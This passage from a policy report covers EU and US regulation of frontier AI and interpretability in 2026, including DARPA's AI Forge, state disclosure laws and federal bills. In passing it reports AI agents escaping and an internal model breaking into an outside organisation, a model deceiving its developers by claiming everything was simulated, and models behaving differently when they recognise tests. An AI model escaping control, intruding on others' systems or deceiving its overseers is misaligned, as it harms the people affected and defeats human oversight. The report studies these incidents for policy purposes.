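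The Office then turned to the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

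Most of the questions concern how many incidents occurred, where Europe was affected and what the companies changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is the closest question to interpretability in the published accounts, but a company could answer it using only measurements of written reasoning. To learn whether activation monitors catch what readers of the chain of thought miss, the Office would have to ask specifically how much the two methods' detections overlap.

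It is unclear how far the Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach, and the Act has exemptions for research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Code supports a broad reading because it covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The research exemption would be easiest to claim for the internal Anthropic model that broke into an outside organisation, and hardest for models already on the market.

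Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation of any model. An open letter summarised by Uuk, and supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, urges the EU to use all its powers if necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also asks for the capacity to verify what developers report, because compliance with the most demanding obligations still rests on their own declarations.

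## United States policy: research funding, disclosure and audits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies have treated interpretability mainly as a research subject, while several states have passed disclosure laws and Congress has debated mandatory audits. The most prominent federal commitment came in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan's reasons for including it were largely military. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, it says experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives depend on it.

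### What followed the AI Action Plan

The plan called for a research programme led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in partnership with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. According to IAPS, a think tank, a forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan would also include interpretability under the plan. The plan also recommended that the Pentagon and other departments organise hackathons for outside experts.

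The DARPA programme took about ten months to appear. In September 2025 the White House sent agency heads a memo listing interpretability among the priorities for federally funded research, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In January 2026 eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on research problems. The programme began on 1 June, when DARPA announced it in *AI Forge* (2026).

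AI Forge pays university teams to work on interpretability, control and robustness. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's forum page, each university may submit one proposal per cycle, awards last twelve months, new calls should come about every six months, and first-cycle projects could cost at most $1.5 million, excluding computing. In late August the page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page still listed no awards in late October, although it reported nearly 130 responses to the agency's request for information. No later award can be found.

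The budget is also small. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a statement from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, that gives AI Forge's budget as $40 million but does not say what period it covers. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the first cycle's maximum, and an even split among the three subjects would leave about $13 million for interpretability. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an AI-for-science programme more than a hundred times as large. NSF, a partner in both, may have less to spend, because the president's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*.

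Some of the interpretability money may go to research that never examines a model's internals. The programme's main guide for applicants, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), sets five interpretability challenges:

- causal explanations that let operators predict what a model will do
- tracing failures that build up over many steps, without access to internals
- automated explanations for different kinds of user
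- methods for following an AI agent's goals, plans and memory
- ways to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries

The second challenge is black-box by definition, and the fifth concerns checking a system's results, which may not require looking inside it. This breadth suits a military user who cares more about failures than methods, but it means the programme's spending will overstate support for interpretability in the sense used here.

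DARPA's account of the field is otherwise realistic. Its guide states that interpretability methods do not currently scale, that many of them show only correlations, and that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful. DARPA also offers university teams access to frontier models. According to GovSignals' page, this access comes through the cloud in the first cycle, and applicants estimate the model credits they need. If those credits cover only ordinary use of a company's model, a team could study the model's answers but would have to do causal work on open-weight models.

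The rest of the plan has fewer documented results. The government had already asked for comments on a new R&D strategy between 29 April and 29 May 2025 (NITRD, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, 2025). Eighteen months later, no published strategy can be found, nor any hackathon held under the plan's interpretability heading. A national security technology strategy of August 2026 lists "interpretability and control" as one of twelve AI subfields, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, but the White House still has to write the detailed version.

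*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, another DARPA programme, as combining machine learning with automated logical reasoning. CLARA aims to build systems that are easier to explain, rather than to explain existing language models. DARPA did not present it as a response to the plan.

This pattern is typical of the plan as a whole. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts seven of the 103 recommendations as completed by late August, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public evidence. It finds that agencies did best on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document. AI Forge has likewise produced a guide, a forum and a call for proposals, but no published research. Some delay is normal for a new research programme, but even if DARPA made its first awards in December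 2026, those projects would not finish until more than two years after the plan appeared.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more detailed. It recommends that the government invest in basic interpretability research, sign joint research agreements with companies and specialist organisations, and prefer interpretable systems when buying AI for important uses.

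The research proposal has had the most success, though only in part. It called for the new R&D strategy to name interpretability as a strategic priority, so that the White House budget office could tell agencies to budget for it and Congress could then provide the money. The September 2025 memo told agencies to prioritise the subject even without the strategy. However, AI Forge makes ordinary research awards and does not appear to use most of the suggested funding methods. These include tax credits, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Such a promise might attract companies that would never apply for a university award, but the government would first have to define what makes a tool good enough to buy.

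Under the proposed research agreements, government experts would attack AI systems intended for important uses, and interpretability researchers would help repair the weaknesses the experts found. AI Forge brings together some of the same participants, but its funding goes to universities, and national laboratories may not join the research teams. CAISI has signed voluntary agreements with developers. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes them as covering evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those evaluations could expose the kind of weaknesses the proposed agreements target, but nothing published about CAISI's agreements commits anyone to using interpretability to explain or repair them.

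The government does not appear to have adopted the procurement preference. The Federation of American Scientists argued for it again after the Action Plan came out.

### How could an agency rank interpretability?

An agency can prefer the more interpretable of two systems only if it knows which one that is. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is "currently challenging" and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology might develop standard measures, but warns that this could be premature.

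The author also suggests treating a lack of understanding as a cost. An agency could then compare bids by

price + (chance of an undetected failure × cost of that failure).

Suppose one system costs $10 million, another costs $11 million but comes with evidence about its internals, and an undetected failure would cost $50 million. The more expensive system is the better buy if the evidence lowers the chance of an undetected failure by more than two percentage points. This is a sensible way to compare them, but nobody can currently say how much the evidence lowers that chance, because detection rates for planted flaws are a poor guide to detection rates for natural ones.

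An agency would therefore be tempted to use an easier measure, such as how accurately a tool rebuilds a model's activations. Different measures can produce opposite rankings. For example, one bidder's tool might account for 80% of the variation in its model's activations and let people correctly predict the effect of changing an input 60% of the time, while a rival's tool accounts for 65% of the variation but lets people predict correctly 75% of the time. Natural language autoencoders rebuild activations fairly well, but they did not improve predictions in the prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues.

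Interpretability also depends on who is studying the model. A developer with a large research team may find the same model much easier to study than a small contractor would, so a general preference for interpretable models could favour large developers whether or not the buyer's own staff could understand the product. Anthropic would have an interest in such a rule, since Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations.

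A narrower test would not require a general ranking. An agency buying a system to sort reports by urgency could alter details in a set of reports and ask bidders to predict which changes would affect the order. It would give credit only for accuracy beyond what ordinary queries to the system could achieve. The test would need a large sample. If ordinary queries gave 75% accuracy and an interpretability tool 82%, each on a separate sample of 200 reports, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight percentage points, so the seven-point gain could be chance. Several hundred more reports would show whether the gain was real, and that extra testing might be worthwhile for a weapons system but not for a tool that drafts letters.

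According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including the one that runs much of federal purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI. To learn from paying extra for interpretability, an agency would need to record later failures and whether the extra evidence had helped to prevent or explain them. Until some agency does that, a contractual right to test the system and inspect its activations would be more useful than an interpretability score.

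### Amodei's case for disclosure and more time

In 2025, Amodei preferred a disclosure rule to a mandate. The rule would cover companies' safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model. He expected disclosure to let companies learn from one another and to show the public which of them behaved more responsibly.

Disclosure places little burden on companies and does not commit regulators to an immature method. However, readers may reward companies for describing a lot of interpretability work, whether or not it affected a decision. The Federation's memo also says that disclosure alone might not be enough to rank companies' efforts. Under a more useful rule, companies would state which claims about a model depended on internal evidence and what result would have changed their minds. Anthropic's system cards contain a great deal of white-box evidence but seldom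 describe what result would have changed the company's mind.

Amodei also argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. His main reason was that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI, but he thought a lead could also give researchers more time to work on interpretability. With a lead of one or two years, American companies could use some of that time to improve their interpretability tools before building the most powerful systems. He expected competition to rule out any slowdown if the two countries were level.

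By Amodei's own forecasts, using a full two-year lead to wait would move the arrival of extremely powerful AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 or 2029, still at least a year before his earliest date for reliable interpretability. But he did not regard the race as all-or-nothing, since each advance in interpretability makes some problems easier to find. This supports a delay as a way to get somewhat better tools, but not as a way to finish the "brain scan" in time.

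A lead also helps only if companies are willing to use it to slow down or pause. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a criticism discussed by Mowshowitz, objected that the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, but a company that wants this flexibility cannot offer much certainty that it would use a lead to pause.

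The Next Web cites Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, who argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI and notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. This figure does not refute Amodei's argument, because downloads measure how widely people use open models and are weak evidence of which country has the most capable ones. The Wilson Center reported in August that the administration had not made major changes to the chip controls it inherited. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, members of both parties wanted stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

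### His case for the power to block a release

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks had been too poorly defined for good rules in 2023 and 2024, but that Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities had since shown that frontier models could threaten national security. He proposed that outside testers examine every model above a set level of computing power for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

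He does not list interpretability among the elements of the new system. Interpretability would matter most in tests for loss of control, because these concern what a model tends to do, while tests of cyber or biological abilities can often rely on what the model can do when asked.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The computing threshold only partly answers the complaint about dominance. Small developers would fall below the threshold, but a new competitor crossing it for the first time would have less revenue to cover the cost of testing. Amodei himself says that regulators often lack the information they need and can impose burdens that achieve little.

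That difficulty is particularly serious for loss of control. A regulator with results as ambiguous as those from suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 would have good reason to demand further tests, but weak grounds for banning the model. If it waited for conclusive internal evidence, it might never use its power. It could instead require the developer to show that a model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests, and block the release if the developer could not. The company would then bear the consequences of uncertainty, but some safe models would be delayed.

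Critics also questioned how firmly Anthropic stood behind the proposal. In the autumn, a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. Calvin argued that it would override significant parts of state law while making it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it stronger than a rival House bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. In his reply, Amodei cited the June essay as an example of advocacy that had hurt Anthropic, because the company was "attacked intensely" for it. The essay had already asked for narrow powers with protection against political abuse, so part of the dispute is about how narrow those powers can be before a regulator can no longer use them.

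### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the approach that Amodei favoured in 2025, and Anthropic supported all three. Amodei groups them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. Developers choose their own methods. The summary could include a test that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, but a company that relied entirely on behavioural tests could also comply.

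SB 53 requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to undermine their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception is harder to establish than an intrusion. In the Mythos 5 incidents, even activation readings did not settle whether the model believed its own claim that everything was simulated. A developer that waited for proof of what the model believed before reporting could delay indefinitely. Regulators would do better to expect a report as soon as the behaviour looks deceptive, and to accept evidence from the model's internals later as part of the explanation.

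The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so nobody can yet judge what companies will disclose under it. Unlike the disclosure laws, California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would give the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. A certifier could accept interpretability results, but if it overrated a test, the developer might gain both a certificate and a defence in court.

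In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could ask to see white-box results, but the accord's value as a source of evidence will depend on what each company lets its auditor examine and publish.

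### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law at the beginning of December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The most detailed attempt began in June with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months to check their compliance with those plans. The auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years, more than seven times the figure given for AI Forge.

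The drafters then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the largest models to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

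The main obstacle has been the effect on state law. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that give more protection than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The change matters for interpretability because a state could still ask for evidence from a model's internals even if Congress did not. Technology companies prefer a single national standard, and they reasonably argue that fifty different rules about such evidence would be costly when experts do not agree on one.

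Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require audits of high-risk systems for discrimination based on political views, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Auditors could look for such bias with probes, but varying the politics expressed in a prompt and comparing the answers is simpler and measures the outcome directly.

| Instrument | Main demand | Place of interpretability |
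|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Federal research on interpretability, control and robustness | Required as a research subject for agencies, not as a duty on developers |
| California SB 53 | Published risk framework and assessments; incident reports | Could serve as evidence |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certification by approved private bodies | Could serve as evidence, if the certifier accepts it |
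| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of safety practices; incident reports | Could serve as evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure of safety practices; incident reports | Could serve as evidence |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Could serve as evidence for the auditor |
| Great American AI Act draft | Audits every six months against the developer's own plan | Could serve as evidence; full access to systems might include activations |
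| FRONTIER Act | Published risk plans and independent verification | Could serve as evidence |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft | Audits for political discrimination | Could serve as evidence, but behavioural tests are simpler |
| Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | Mandatory outside tests and a power to block release | Not mentioned among its elements; could serve as evidence on loss of control |

The draft Great American AI Act would give auditors better access than METR had when it reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. But an auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own plan will examine interpretability work only if the plan relies on it. A company could fail the audit for not keeping a promise to measure unspoken evaluation awareness, but pass if it had never made the promise, so the rule could discourage the commitments that would make audits informative. Lawmakers could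 remove that incentive by requiring every plan to explain how the company would know if its tests were misleading, without prescribing a method.

Any bill that the House and Senate do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect many investigations of AI companies but are unsure what legislation will follow.
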